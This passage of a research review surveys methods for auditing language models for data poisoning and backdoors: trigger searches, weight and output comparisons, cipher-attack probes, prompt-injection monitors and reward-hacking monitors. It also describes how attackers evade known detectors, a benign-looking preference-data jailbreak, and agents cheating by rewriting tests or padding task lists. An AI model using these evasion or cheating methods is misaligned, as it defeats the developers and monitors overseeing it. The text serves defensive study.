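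In this study, access to the data was therefore more useful than knowledge of the target. This result depends on the poison being blatant, as Lamerton and Roger acknowledge. They did not test a monitor that knew about the loyalty, so the results do not show whether a description of it would have helped. A description might at least have prevented some false alarms. The two clean conversations that received the top rating in the most diluted sample contained explicit material, which a monitor looking for political violence could have ignored.

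### Questioning models trained on Phantom Transfer data

The poisoned data in Phantom Transfer passes even filters designed with knowledge of the attack, so questioning the trained model matters more. Draganov and colleagues audited four models trained to favour Ronald Reagan and four with a trigger, which favoured Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan. For comparison they used an unpoisoned Gemma 3, which is a well-matched control only for the poisoned versions of Gemma 3. Any other model could score differently from it for reasons unrelated to the poison.

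They ran Petri with its default instructions to find a secret or a quirk, and with custom instructions that named the attack family. The custom instructions were to look for favouritism towards people, countries or ideologies in the models without a trigger, and for a backdoor or other conditional behaviour in the models with one.

| Petri's score, from 0 to 10 | Instructions | Poisoned Gemma 3 | Unpoisoned Gemma 3 |
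|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually positive sentiment (no trigger) | Default | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unusually positive sentiment (no trigger) | Look for favouritism | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Signs of a backdoor (with trigger) | Default | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Signs of a backdoor (with trigger) | Look for a backdoor | 5.0 | 4.8 |

Telling Petri to look for a backdoor raised the poisoned model's score by 3.7 points and the unpoisoned model's by 3.3. The instruction seems to have made Petri more likely to flag either model, but hardly better at distinguishing between them. The favouritism instruction did better because it raised only the poisoned model's score. But that score was still low, and the other three poisoned models scored no more than 1.1 with the same instruction.

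Four simple questions worked much better on the models without a trigger. Draganov and colleagues asked each model what it should remember to mention, what it should remember not to mention, what its favourite thing was, and who or what it was loyal to. GPT-5 then judged that something was off in 100% of the evaluations of each of the four poisoned models and 30% of the control's. Prefills gave less consistent results, with 60% for the poisoned Gemma 3, 100% for OLMo 2 and 40% for the control.

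The judge usually failed to identify what was wrong. It mentioned Reagan in 40% of its explanations for GPT-4.1 and 30% for Gemma 3, and never for the other two models. These questions also reflect some knowledge of the attack. "What's your favorite thing?" is an obvious question for someone who suspects a planted preference, and it closely resembles the questions the researchers used to test whether the attack had worked.

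Direct questions did much worse on the models with a trigger. The judge detected something unusual in 20% of evaluations for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini and none for OLMo 2, compared with 10% for the control. Gemma 3 was an exception at 80%. The judge never identified a backdoor from the direct questions, even for Gemma 3, and never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

An auditor who questions the trained model would probably gain the most from knowing the trigger. To check that the attack worked, Draganov and colleagues asked the models for their favourite religion "in the context of" Reagan. An auditor who was told that Reagan was the trigger could ask similar questions on a range of subjects, with and without his name, and compare the answers. The researchers did not test an auditor with this information.

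### Training the model on a suspected behaviour

An auditor that is allowed to fine-tune the model may not need the trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five models that each misbehaved only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. One model, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. They trained a control for each model that never misbehaved. Ten prefill and role-playing techniques drew the bad behaviour from the models and their controls at indistinguishable rates.

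The researchers then trained both models in each pair on 450 examples of the suspected behaviour without the trigger. They updated a small, random share of each model's parameters, which made the behaviour hard to learn from scratch, but a model that already had it in some situations only had to extend it to others. When they updated 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden behaviour showed more of it than its control in all five pairs. Neither model learned the behaviour if they updated too few parameters, and both learned it if they updated too many.

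This method can also work without a clean control model by using other behaviours for comparison, much as Lamerton and Roger used other politicians. The output of Qwen 3.6, an ordinary public model, sometimes includes false claims that it has run code. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters on examples of these claims produced 64% of the effect of training all of them. The same limited training on angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs had no effect.

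The auditor's guess does not have to be exact. Kane and colleagues tested seven of the models from Sheshadri and colleagues' game with examples that were related to the hidden behaviour but did not match it. For a model trained to be sceptical of AI legislation, the examples dismissed a company's internal safety checks. Limited training still separated all seven from the original model. But the researchers chose these seven partly because their hidden behaviours were clear. They also have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

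An auditor who suspected the travel assistant of covert advertising could train both the assistant and its original model on a few hundred answers that recommend Fernhill, then see which learned to recommend it sooner. The auditor could do this without thinking of rain, but it would still need to suspect tea or something close to it.

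## Can an auditor find the target if it knows only the kind of attack?

Once researchers have publicly described a family of attacks, any developer can prepare for it, but no developer can know in advance which brand or politician the next attacker will choose. A developer worried about covert advertising knows that the travel assistant may be promoting a brand, but still has to search for which brand it is (Fernhill) and what triggers the promotion (rain).

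Suppose the auditor lists 100 possible targets and 50 possible triggers, and holds 20 test conversations for each pair. That makes

100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 conversations.

An auditor told the trigger would need only 2,000, and one told the target only 1,000.

The numbers multiply only if a conversation has to contain both the right target and the right trigger. The secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied required both, but in the tea case rain alone is enough. An auditor could hold 20 conversations about each of the 50 situations, 1,000 in all, and see which brands turn up, including brands it would never have listed.

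If the auditor does have to test pairs, it can use far fewer conversations by dropping most pairs early. Suppose the right pair reveals the behaviour in 70% of conversations, and any other pair produces something suspicious in 5%. Three conversations per pair would expose the right one 97% of the time, and about 14% of the wrong pairs would also look suspicious. Running the other 17 conversations only on the suspicious pairs brings the total to about 27,000 conversations.

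Long lists also produce more false alarms, as checking many features usually does. At a false positive rate of 1% per pair, a clean model would set off about 50 false alarms.

An auditor cannot feasibly try every possible target if it has no list and the target could be any text. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues consider a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a planted sentence of seven tokens. The sentence could be any of 32,000^7 sequences, or about 3 × 10^31.

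### Ways to shorten the list

Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the attack makes the model give one fixed text, whatever the question. A model trained to do so also learns to continue the text once it has begun. The auditor therefore adds a possible first token after each of 20 ordinary prompts and lets the model continue. Planted text comes out much the same after every prompt, unlike normal continuations. The auditor has to try roughly 32,000 starting points instead of 10^31 sentences. Across 153 models, a poisoned model scored higher than a clean one 98% of the time on average, compared with 61% for older methods. The tea recommendations would fit the assumption less well, because their wording varies with the question.

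An auditor can also build up a trigger one token at a time. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this from a shortlist of single tokens. It puts the number of possible triggers of k tokens at about 30,000^k, which is 27 trillion for three tokens. If each step tries every token, extending one starting token to three takes about 60,000 trials. The method works only if part of the trigger already has some effect.

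Part of a trigger is often enough to switch on the behaviour, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). In the smallest model they tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. They also found that poisoned models tend to memorise the poison and will often reproduce it when given only the formatting that comes before a user's message. To find candidate triggers, their scanner collects 510 texts generated this way and picks out recurring strings. It then tests which ones change the model's internal activity and its answers in the way a trigger does.

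*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with no false positives. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. When Sun and colleagues ran it on 18 models with poison tied to a whole task, it flagged none. Fragments of the planted content appeared in the text from all 18, but the scanner searches for a trigger, and these models had none. It also missed two of four models that had a trigger, because those two never reproduced it.

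An auditor with the original model can look for candidates by comparing it with the fine-tuned model. The weight comparison in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* narrowed a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens to one candidate. That token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) turned such differences into ranked lists of words. Its best method put a word naming the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. In the earlier example, testing ten candidate targets instead of 100 would reduce the number of conversations from 100,000 to 10,000.

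The auditor would still have to test the candidates. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained clean models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in those models, so a high rank shows only that the model learned to detect a word, which may be harmless.

### Finding the poisoned task first

Sun and colleagues built Localize-and-Detect for attacks that plant content throughout one task. The auditor can query the model before and after fine-tuning. It assumes that the poisoned task is on its list of 141 tasks and that the planted content appears repeatedly in the same words.

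They tested the method on 108 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The poisoned task was writing verse, a long story or a line of dialogue. The planted content involved a name, place, animal or year. Some attacks repeated the same word or sentence, while others drew on a category, such as the countries of Central America.

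To find the task, the auditor takes up to 30 prompts for each candidate and has the original model begin an answer to each. Both models then read the same prompt and answer, and the auditor compares the probabilities they give to each next token. If those probabilities are p and q, and m is their average, the difference is

½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m),

where KL measures how poorly one distribution stands in for another. The result is zero if the models agree, and highest if they would never choose the same token. The auditor averages it over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest scores.

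Fine-tuning on clean data also changes these probabilities, so the auditor next has both models write 90 answers for each of the three tasks. It looks for strings of up to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers, ignoring strings that the original model also produces or that repeat the prompt. If one string appears in at least 60% of the answers, the auditor reports poisoning.

If the contractor had tied Fernhill to packing lists, the name would appear in most of the assistant's lists and in none of the original model's. With rain as the trigger, the name might never appear in even 60% of the assistant's lists, because many requests for packing lists do not mention rain.

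The poisoned task ranked in the top three for 73 of the 108 models, but first for only 12. For the other 96, the top-ranked task was one of two question-writing tasks that also ranked high in clean models. The full audit named the right task for 56 models and a wrong task for one. It did much better when the attack worked: it was right for 45 of the 53 models that showed the planted content in at least 60% of their answers, and for 11 of the other 55. Much of this difference arises because the audit uses the same 60% as its alarm threshold.

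The audit flagged one of 30 clean models, which had picked up a habit of writing "make sure". With so few models, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Sun and colleagues also designed some of the filtering rules after looking at false alarms on these same models. But the audit flagged none of six clean models they trained later.

| Version of the audit | Right task named | Clean models flagged |
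|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56 of 108 | 1 of 30 |
| All 141 tasks searched for recurring strings | 16 of 108 | 21 of 30 |
| Test instructions for the poisoned tasks reworded | 34 of 108 | 0 of 12 |
| Poisoned task missing from the list | 0 of 108 | No figure |

Searching every task instead of only the shortlist took 31 times as much computing and made the audit nearly useless. Most of the extra false alarms came from one dialogue-summarising task, not from chance. This task was part of the models' ordinary training data, and it scored highest in 20 of the 21 clean models that were flagged. A higher threshold would have avoided some of these alarms but missed more poison.

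The comparison with the original model matters just as much. Without it, an auditor told which task was poisoned flagged 107 of the 108 poisoned models, but also 28 of the 30 clean ones.

When Sun and colleagues took the poisoned task off the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. For the other eight, it named the wrong task but reported all or part of the planted content, because the poison had spread to other tasks. Anyone reading those eight reports would probably have discovered the attack anyway.

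An auditor can miss the right task even when it is on the list. In 16 older models with poison in two other listed tasks, the right task reached the top three only once, though only six of those attacks worked reliably. The ordinary training data also affects the ranking. When Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the poisoned models with ordinary examples from 100 tasks instead of 20, the number of correct reports fell from eight to one. Lengthening the shortlist to ten tasks brought it back to eight, but lowered it from eight to six on the models trained with ordinary examples from 20 tasks, and an auditor wouldn't know which kind of model it had.

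### Trying 24,000 possible triggers

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) study an auditor that knows which behaviour to look for, such as a model that stops refusing harmful requests, but not what triggers it. The auditor has the model's weights but no training data and no original or clean model for comparison, and it does not know whether the model is poisoned. They built about 800 poisoned models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test defences under these conditions.

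The most successful defence was also the simplest. It inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the feared behaviour followed. This requires about 3.6 million answers for one model, although some of the attacks need only a one-word answer.

The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of attack and model, and in the top three in 17. Three other methods, which used the model's gradients to construct a trigger, never recovered the real one. They found strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons.

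The look-up had two advantages a real auditor would lack. The trigger was always on the list, and the researchers inserted every candidate at the position used in training. Some models have vocabularies of about 152,000 tokens, so a random 24,000 of them would include a particular one-token trigger only about one time in six. A list of single tokens would not contain a longer phrase, though part of the phrase might be enough to set off the behaviour.

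Hughes and colleagues do not give an overall false positive rate, but some models reacted to almost any token. The median random token made one Llama model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model that was supposed to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In two other cases, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th.

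Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to set off is suspicious in itself. This is certainly a reason not to deploy the model, but it is weak evidence of poisoning, because Egler and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can also damage safeguards. If the auditor had the original model, it could at least check whether that model reacted to random tokens in the same way.

The paper proposes a second test to separate real triggers from strings that only break the model's safeguards. The test uses the model's weights to measure how much a candidate suppresses the mechanism behind refusals. It removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers, but the paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so the method still needs a trial with a cut-off fixed in advance.

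A list of possible triggers can sometimes expose a backdoor even if the exact trigger isn't on it. One backdoor was set off by various ways of referring to Joe Biden, but in a Llama model the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, up to 97% of the time. An auditor who thought to try any of these presidents could have found it.

Another attack made models speak negatively of Elon Musk whenever he came up. It had no separate trigger, and Hughes and colleagues say that nobody would notice it without already suspecting the target. But an auditor who knew the attack family could search for the target with only 2,000 conversations, 20 about each of 100 public figures. The search would fail mainly if the attacker had chosen somebody less famous.

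### Attackers who know the detector

Publishing a detection method can help attackers as well as developers. To test this, Sun and colleagues wrote poisoned data for 12 models as an attacker might if they knew the audit looks for recurring strings. The attack success rate fell in all 12, by a median of 56 percentage points, and the audit's string search still detected seven. Only two of the attacks still worked in at least 60% of answers, and the full audit caught both.

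This is encouraging, but catching two out of two is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 16%. The 12 models came from six versions of the attack, two of which had not worked well even before the attacker adapted them. All used names as the planted content and came from one model family with one training seed. The attacker also did not know the final detection rules, because Sun and colleagues had not yet settled them. In an earlier trial with three models, an attacker who knew less about the detector kept the attack working in two and escaped detection in one.

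The weight comparison in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* did much worse. An attacker who knew the formula trained eight models to score low on it. The method failed to identify the trigger in any of them, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

The two detectors may differ in whether they measure something the attack depends on. The model learns the planted content through repetition, so an attacker who repeats it less weakens the attack. The trace in the weights seems to be a by-product. Restoring every weight that the detector examined to its original value left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so an attacker could remove the trace without disabling the backdoor.

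Another difference is that the attacker who defeated the weight comparison controlled the training itself, whereas the tea contractor can only supply data. Publishing a detector is therefore probably less risky if it looks for something the attack depends on, especially when the attacker can change only the data. Some risk remains even then, because the attacker in *Phantom Transfer* controlled only the data and could still screen it with a filter the defender was likely to use.

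Developers can publish a method without publishing every detail of how they use it. Sun and colleagues note that an attacker could evade their audit by poisoning a task not on its list, which is harder if the list is private. Using several detectors should also help. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that one kind of evasion defeated comparisons of the models' outputs and internal activity, while another defeated comparisons of their weights. No single method worked against both, but an attacker facing both kinds of detector would have to evade them in the same model.

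## Does preparation for known attacks carry over to new ones?

Developers mostly prepare for poisoning by studying published attacks. They can train a detector on examples of those attacks, or describe the attacks to a person or a language model. Whether either kind of preparation carries over to an unpublished attack depends on how that attack differs from the published ones, and it can differ in at least three ways.

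| How the attack is new | In the tea example | In an attack that uses a cipher |
|---|---|---|
| A new variant of a known attack | Another contractor promotes boots to customers who mention mud | The attacker scrambles the alphabet in a different order |
| A new family with the same purpose | The contractor adds invented news stories that praise Fernhill | The attacker hides the messages in poems |
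| A new class with a different mechanism | The contractor supplies curt replies that never mention tea | The attacker stops using hidden messages |

An attack from a new family differs from known attacks in the details of how it works but leaves the same general kind of evidence, such as text that praises a brand, while an attack from a new class leaves a different kind of evidence or leaves it somewhere else. These distinctions are a matter of judgement, and researchers sometimes call an attack new when it closely resembles an old one.

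Researchers measure carry-over by preparing a detector on some attacks and testing it on others. They can hold back one variant of an attack, a whole family of attacks or a whole dataset. Holding back a dataset tests something different, because the format, topics and style are new even if the attacks are familiar. If the detector is a language model, a held-back attack may not be new to it, because its pretraining data may have described the attack.

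### Ciphers that the detector had not seen

The clearest success comes from *CIFR*, a benchmark that *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduced in August 2025. Each attack fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The detector has to flag harmful messages that users send to the fine-tuned model, and it does not examine the training data.

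Three of the ciphers, called Walnut, each scramble the alphabet in a different order. Another replaces each character with its standard computer code, and a fifth, the Polybius square, replaces each letter with its position in a grid. The last two hide the message in the first or last words of a poem's lines.

The detector is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text). The probe takes the activations from one middle layer at the end of the message, multiplies each by a learned weight, and turns the total into a probability that the message is harmful. The researchers trained a single probe on activations from many fine-tuned models. The training set included harmless fine-tuned models, two Walnut ciphers, the computer codes, and the first-word poems. They held out the third Walnut cipher and the last-word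 poems as new variants, and the Polybius square as a new family.

For comparison, the researchers prompted an ordinary Claude model and the fine-tuned model itself to do the same job. They warned both models about encoded messages and gave an example. In Claude's prompt, they also mentioned harmful messages hidden "within seemingly benign text", which is a fair description of the poems.

| Cipher | Relation to the probe's training | Caught by the probe | Caught by Claude | Caught by the fine-tuned model |
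|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-word poems | Included | 100% | 45.8% | 87.4% |
| Last-word poems | New variant | 99.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% |
| Third Walnut cipher | New variant | 96.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Polybius square | New family | 99.5% | 100% | 99.7% |

The paper's main result is that the probe was over 99% accurate on every cipher except the third Walnut. It also made very few mistakes on the harmless fine-tuned models. Claude did slightly better on text that looks like gibberish, but missed more than half of the first-word poems. The warning about hidden messages evidently did not lead it to read the first word of each line in sequence.

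The probe's advantage on the poems may come partly from its access to the fine-tuned model's activations. That model has learned the cipher, so its activations can reflect what the hidden message means, while Claude sees only verse. But even that model missed more than a tenth of the poems when the researchers asked it directly.

Training on known ciphers helped a probe handle new ones. The probe had limited success when trained only on plain text. Adding one family of ciphers to its training improved its results dramatically, and adding more families improved them further.

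Every enciphered message in the test was harmful, so a detector that flagged anything in a cipher would have had a perfect score. This makes it less clear what the probe had learned to recognise. The researchers also removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this about a hundred times with almost no loss of accuracy. They take this to mean that the model represents harm in many ways at once, but it could also mean that the two groups of messages differed in many ways that had little to do with harm.

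The new family was also similar to those in the training set. The Polybius square replaces one letter at a time, as do the Walnut ciphers and the computer codes the probe was trained on. The researchers did not test the probe on attacks that hide information in ordinary wording, such as the codes of Davies and colleagues, where the choice between harmless phrases stands for a quiz answer. Nothing in those exchanges looks encoded, so these attacks belong to a new class. The researchers also didn't test the probe against attackers who knew about it.

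### Preferences that look harmless

A detector has even less evidence of an attack if an honest customer might have submitted exactly the same data. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, May 2026) describes such an attack. It uses preference data, which trains a model to favour one of two answers to each question. All ten questions were harmless, and the model was trained to favour an ordinary helpful answer over a refusal. This made the model less willing to refuse in general. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then complied with 70% of harmful requests, more than ten times its original rate.

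Yoon and colleagues then gave samples from this attack and four earlier ones to five language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's standard content filter had flagged none of the samples, because nothing in them is harmful.

| Attack | What a sample shows | Samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient persona | An instruction to be absolutely obedient | 100% by all five auditors |
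| Refuse, then comply | An answer that starts as a refusal and then helps | 98% to 100% |
| Two-stage training | In the first stage, the same refusal to every harmless question | 62% to 100% |
| Fixed opening | The same few eager words at the start of every answer | 0% by all five |
| Preference data | A helpful answer that ranks above a refusal | 0% by four auditors, 8% by Claude Opus 4.7 |

The auditor's instructions described none of the attacks, so this is not a case of auditors who were prepared for old attacks failing on a new one. The instructions were to look for malicious intent beneath a harmless surface, and to flag a sample if its structure seemed designed to weaken the model's safeguards. They mentioned that a sample might be a preference pair, but not how a preference pair could do damage. This is a little more information than a bare warning, because it includes the attacker's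 purpose, but much less than an explanation of how the attack works.

An attack's age does not explain the results well, even though the earlier attacks may have appeared in the auditors' training data. The fixed-opening attack dates from 2024, and all five auditors missed it. The three detected attacks all left something odd in the sample itself. The test therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that naming an attack's purpose is not enough when the individual samples look normal.

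Describing the mechanism might not have been enough. An auditor told to look for preference pairs that penalise refusals could certainly find them, but it would also flag honest customers. Many models refuse harmless questions too often, and training on such pairs is an obvious remedy. Yoon and colleagues tried it on a small Llama model, using harmless questions that it had wrongly refused. Wrong refusals fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 11% to 87%. An auditor who approved this data because the customer meant no harm would have missed the damage. It would probably do better to ignore intent and predict the training's effect on the model, which a developer can then test.

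OpenAI's own checks consistently blocked the two-stage attack on the GPT-4.1 models, and Yoon and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had learned to recognise its pattern. The preference attack reused the same ten harmless topics and passed the checks. If they are right, OpenAI's preparation for the two-stage attack did not protect it against the preference attack that followed.

### When only the dataset is new

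Monitors that watch language models in use face the same problem, and researchers have tested them on many more attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 public datasets totaling 105,000 prompts, about half of them malicious. Some of the malicious prompts ask directly for something harmful. Others are jailbreaks, which use role-play or other tricks to get around a model's refusals. Still others are prompt injections, in which an email or web page contains instructions meant to hijack an AI agent that reads it.

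Researchers usually evaluate a detector by mixing all the datasets, training it on most of the mixture and testing it on the rest. In this test, a probe on a small Llama model scored a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. Fomin then trained the probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The figure fell to 91.2%. With three other models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

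The ordinary test is too easy because a detector can do well by recognising where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. If all the prompts written like business emails are harmless, the detector can learn to label anything in that style harmless. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Single-class datasets are only part of the explanation, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

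Leaving a dataset out of training does not always make its attack new to the probe. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both contain plainly harmful requests. The probe caught 91% of AdvBench when HarmBench was in its training data, but only 43% of HarmBench when AdvBench was in its training data instead. Other results depended on the model. The Llama probe caught 99% of one unseen dataset of prompt injections, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none of them.

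Fomin also left out whole categories of attack at once. This lowered the share of harmful requests caught from 71% to 45%. It changed the share by one point or less for jailbreaks and prompt injections, but the probe caught only 71% and 62% of those even when their categories were included. In these two categories, examples of the same kind of attack from another source were hardly more useful than examples of different attacks. For one set of malicious emails, the probe did ten points better without the related datasets. All of these rates use the same fixed threshold, so some of the changes may reflect how readily the probe raises an alarm more than how well it distinguishes attacks from harmless inputs.

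Seven standard methods for making a detector less dependent on particular datasets changed its accuracy by −1.75 to +0.7 points. Removing the directions in the activations that identify the dataset lowered accuracy, probably because some of those directions also carry information about whether the prompt is malicious.

Specialised commercial and open-source detectors show a cruder form of this dependence. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports results from BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety centre CeSIA. BELLS separates whether a request is harmful from whether it uses a jailbreak, two questions that are often mixed together in other tests. Some detectors flagged everything inside a familiar jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, and let through plain questions about how to make a bomb. LLM Guard, one of the specialised detectors, did well against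 elaborate jailbreaks but caught none of the requests in base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits.

General language models beat all the specialised detectors on the benchmark's overall score when given only the instruction "Classify the following prompt as harmful or benign" and no description of any jailbreak. Their advantage presumably came from broad training, which would have included plenty of base64, so they were already familiar with the encoding that was new to LLM Guard.

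The comparison is somewhat unfair to detectors designed only to spot jailbreaks, and the overall score leaves out harmless requests in jailbreak form. The tests also date from early 2025 and use models that are now old. Still, LLM Guard's contrasting results on elaborate jailbreaks and on base64 are a good example of training that carried over only to other prompts in familiar styles.

### Describing the attack to a monitor

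Describing an attack in a monitor's prompt differs from training the monitor, because it adds information without changing the model. Fomin tested four sets of instructions with the same small Llama model as the judge. The malicious prompts were all indirect injections, which are hidden in emails, tables or other material that an agent reads.

| Instructions | Injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
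|---|---|---|
| A basic request to classify the prompt | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| The same task, naming indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| The role of a "security analyst" | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the attack more than doubled the share of poisoned data caught and also reduced false alarms. A change of threshold alone can't do both, so the description must have made the judge better at telling poisoned data from clean data. Its d′, a standard measure of this ability, rose from about 1.0 to 1.9.

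With the worked examples, the monitor again caught about twice as many injections, but it raised seven times as many false alarms, and d′ was slightly lower at 1.7. The "security analyst" instruction gave the highest d′, about 2.4, but it would be useless in practice because the monitor flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Results varied so much between instructions that testing a monitor with only one prompt can give a misleading measure of its ability.

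Fomin's comparison is good evidence that a description helps a weak monitor find the attack it describes. Fomin did not run the four prompts on other kinds of attack, so the comparison does not show whether the benefit carries over. A monitor told to look for indirect injection might have become better or worse at spotting jailbreaks.

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared general rules with rules drawn from known attacks. Its monitor reads the passages that most influenced an agent's latest action and checks them against ten written rules about what counts as an injection. In one version, a language model wrote the rules from its general knowledge. In another, it first read 100 samples from the monitor's training data and summarised them. On AgentDojo, a test in which an assistant handles tasks such as email and payments, both versions cut the attack success rate from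 22% to 1% or less.

With no attack under way, the assistant completed 65% of its tasks under the rules from samples, compared with 69% under the general rules and 73% with no monitor. When the rule-writer devoted half of its ten rules to what is *not* an injection, the figure rose to 71%, and the attacks still failed almost every time. Describing normal behaviour may therefore be an easy way to reduce the false alarms that come from describing attacks. But Wang and colleagues had already trained the monitor on 20,000 samples and never ran it without rules, so the rules may have contributed little to its success.

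### Known cheats and a new one

Monitors that look for reward hacking, a form of cheating by AI agents, offer a closer comparison between a list of known attacks and a general instruction. For example, an agent that has to pass a set of software tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Nobody has poisoned any data in these cases, but the monitor similarly has to recognise misconduct of a kind its instructions may not mention.

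Language models given general instructions do well at detecting blatant cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) asked language models to judge whether solutions to programming problems were cheating, shortcuts that only partly solved the problem, or legitimate attempts. Two of the seven judges made no mistakes on clear cases. However, there were only 12 examples of misconduct, and people reviewed few solutions that had not already been flagged, so they could have overlooked subtler cheats.

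Cheating is also easier to detect when the auditor can read the agent's reasoning. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated how suspicious an agent's work looked. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 82% of the cheating when it could read the agent's comments and reasoning, and 44% when it could see only the actions and their results.

Subtler cheats are harder to recognise without a description. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) collected 517 coding conversations, about half of which contained cheating, and asked judges to detect it without showing them the list of 54 types. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read conversations one at a time and 63% when it could compare several, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Some judges noticed a bad solution but classified it as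 poor engineering. Deshpande and colleagues suspected that their definition of cheating was the cause, but the judges still made this mistake when given a more directed prompt.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested both kinds of instruction on a cheat that neither named. The agent had to match customer orders to delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. The two known cheats were removing unfinished orders from the list and marking an order complete without the right records. The new cheat was adding unrelated orders and completing those. For example, an agent that had finished two of its four orders could raise its score from 50% to 67% (four of six) by adding and completing two more.

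One set of instructions for the monitor described the two known cheats and defined manipulation as only those two. The other gave them only as examples and defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress, which includes the new cheat.

With a full log of the agent's actions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite performed about equally well under both sets of instructions. In real runs by a small agent, it caught 10 of 14 known cheats and flagged 1 of 35 honest failures with the closed list. With the general definition, it caught 11 of the cheats and flagged 3 of the honest failures. It flagged none of the 25 scripted examples of the new cheat under either set.

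Under the general definition, all 25 of Gemini's explanations mentioned the work on unrelated orders, but Gemini did not infer that this work had raised the score. It even flagged 7 of 25 honest failures under the same instructions, perhaps because mistakes had left a larger gap between the agent's score and its real progress. Kezendirane suggests turning the general definition into a procedure by asking the monitor to recalculate the score without the suspicious action, but has not tested this.

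A much weaker monitor, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged all 25 examples of the new cheat and none of the 25 honest failures. But it misidentified the new cheat as a known one. In every explanation, it described the agent as removing required orders from its list, when the agent had added unrelated ones. The mistake still led to correct flags because both cheats change the list, but it would not help against a cheat that leaves the list alone. When Kezendirane gave the monitor a more detailed summary of each change, the monitor still flagged every cheat, but it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures.

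A short program with one rule for each known cheat caught all 14 known cases, with one false alarm, but caught none of the new ones. A program like this may be better than any language model for attacks that a developer can describe exactly.

Kezendirane registered the plan before collecting the data and repeated the result on new examples, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But all the new cheats came from one script in one artificial task, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a small model that ran with very little reasoning. A stronger model might well make the connection it missed.

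### How far the carry-over goes

Training on examples can prepare a detector for new variants of a known attack. The cipher probe is fairly convincing evidence of this, although Fomin's results show that a change of format or source can be enough to undo the benefit. For new families with the same purpose, the one clear success is the Polybius square, which closely resembles ciphers in the probe's training data. LLM Guard's failure on base64 is a reason not to expect the same elsewhere. No detector in these studies reliably caught one class of attack after training on examples of another.

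The evidence that written descriptions help with new attacks is weaker. Naming an attack helped Fomin's judge find that attack, but in Kezendirane's study, the only direct test on an unnamed attack, a definition that covered the new cheat did no better than a list that excluded it. The preference data comes closest to testing a new class of attack, and there the auditors missed almost everything even though they knew the attacker's purpose. None of these studies compared an auditor given a detailed account of one poisoning mechanism with a generic auditor on a different mechanism.

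## What do malware and intrusion detection show?

Antivirus companies have spent decades preparing for known attacks and then facing new ones, so computer security has much more evidence than data-poisoning research does on whether such preparation carries over to new attacks.

A hypothetical free photo viewer displays pictures as promised, but in the background it also copies the passwords saved in the user's browser and sends them to a thief's server. Defenders could catch it in three ways.

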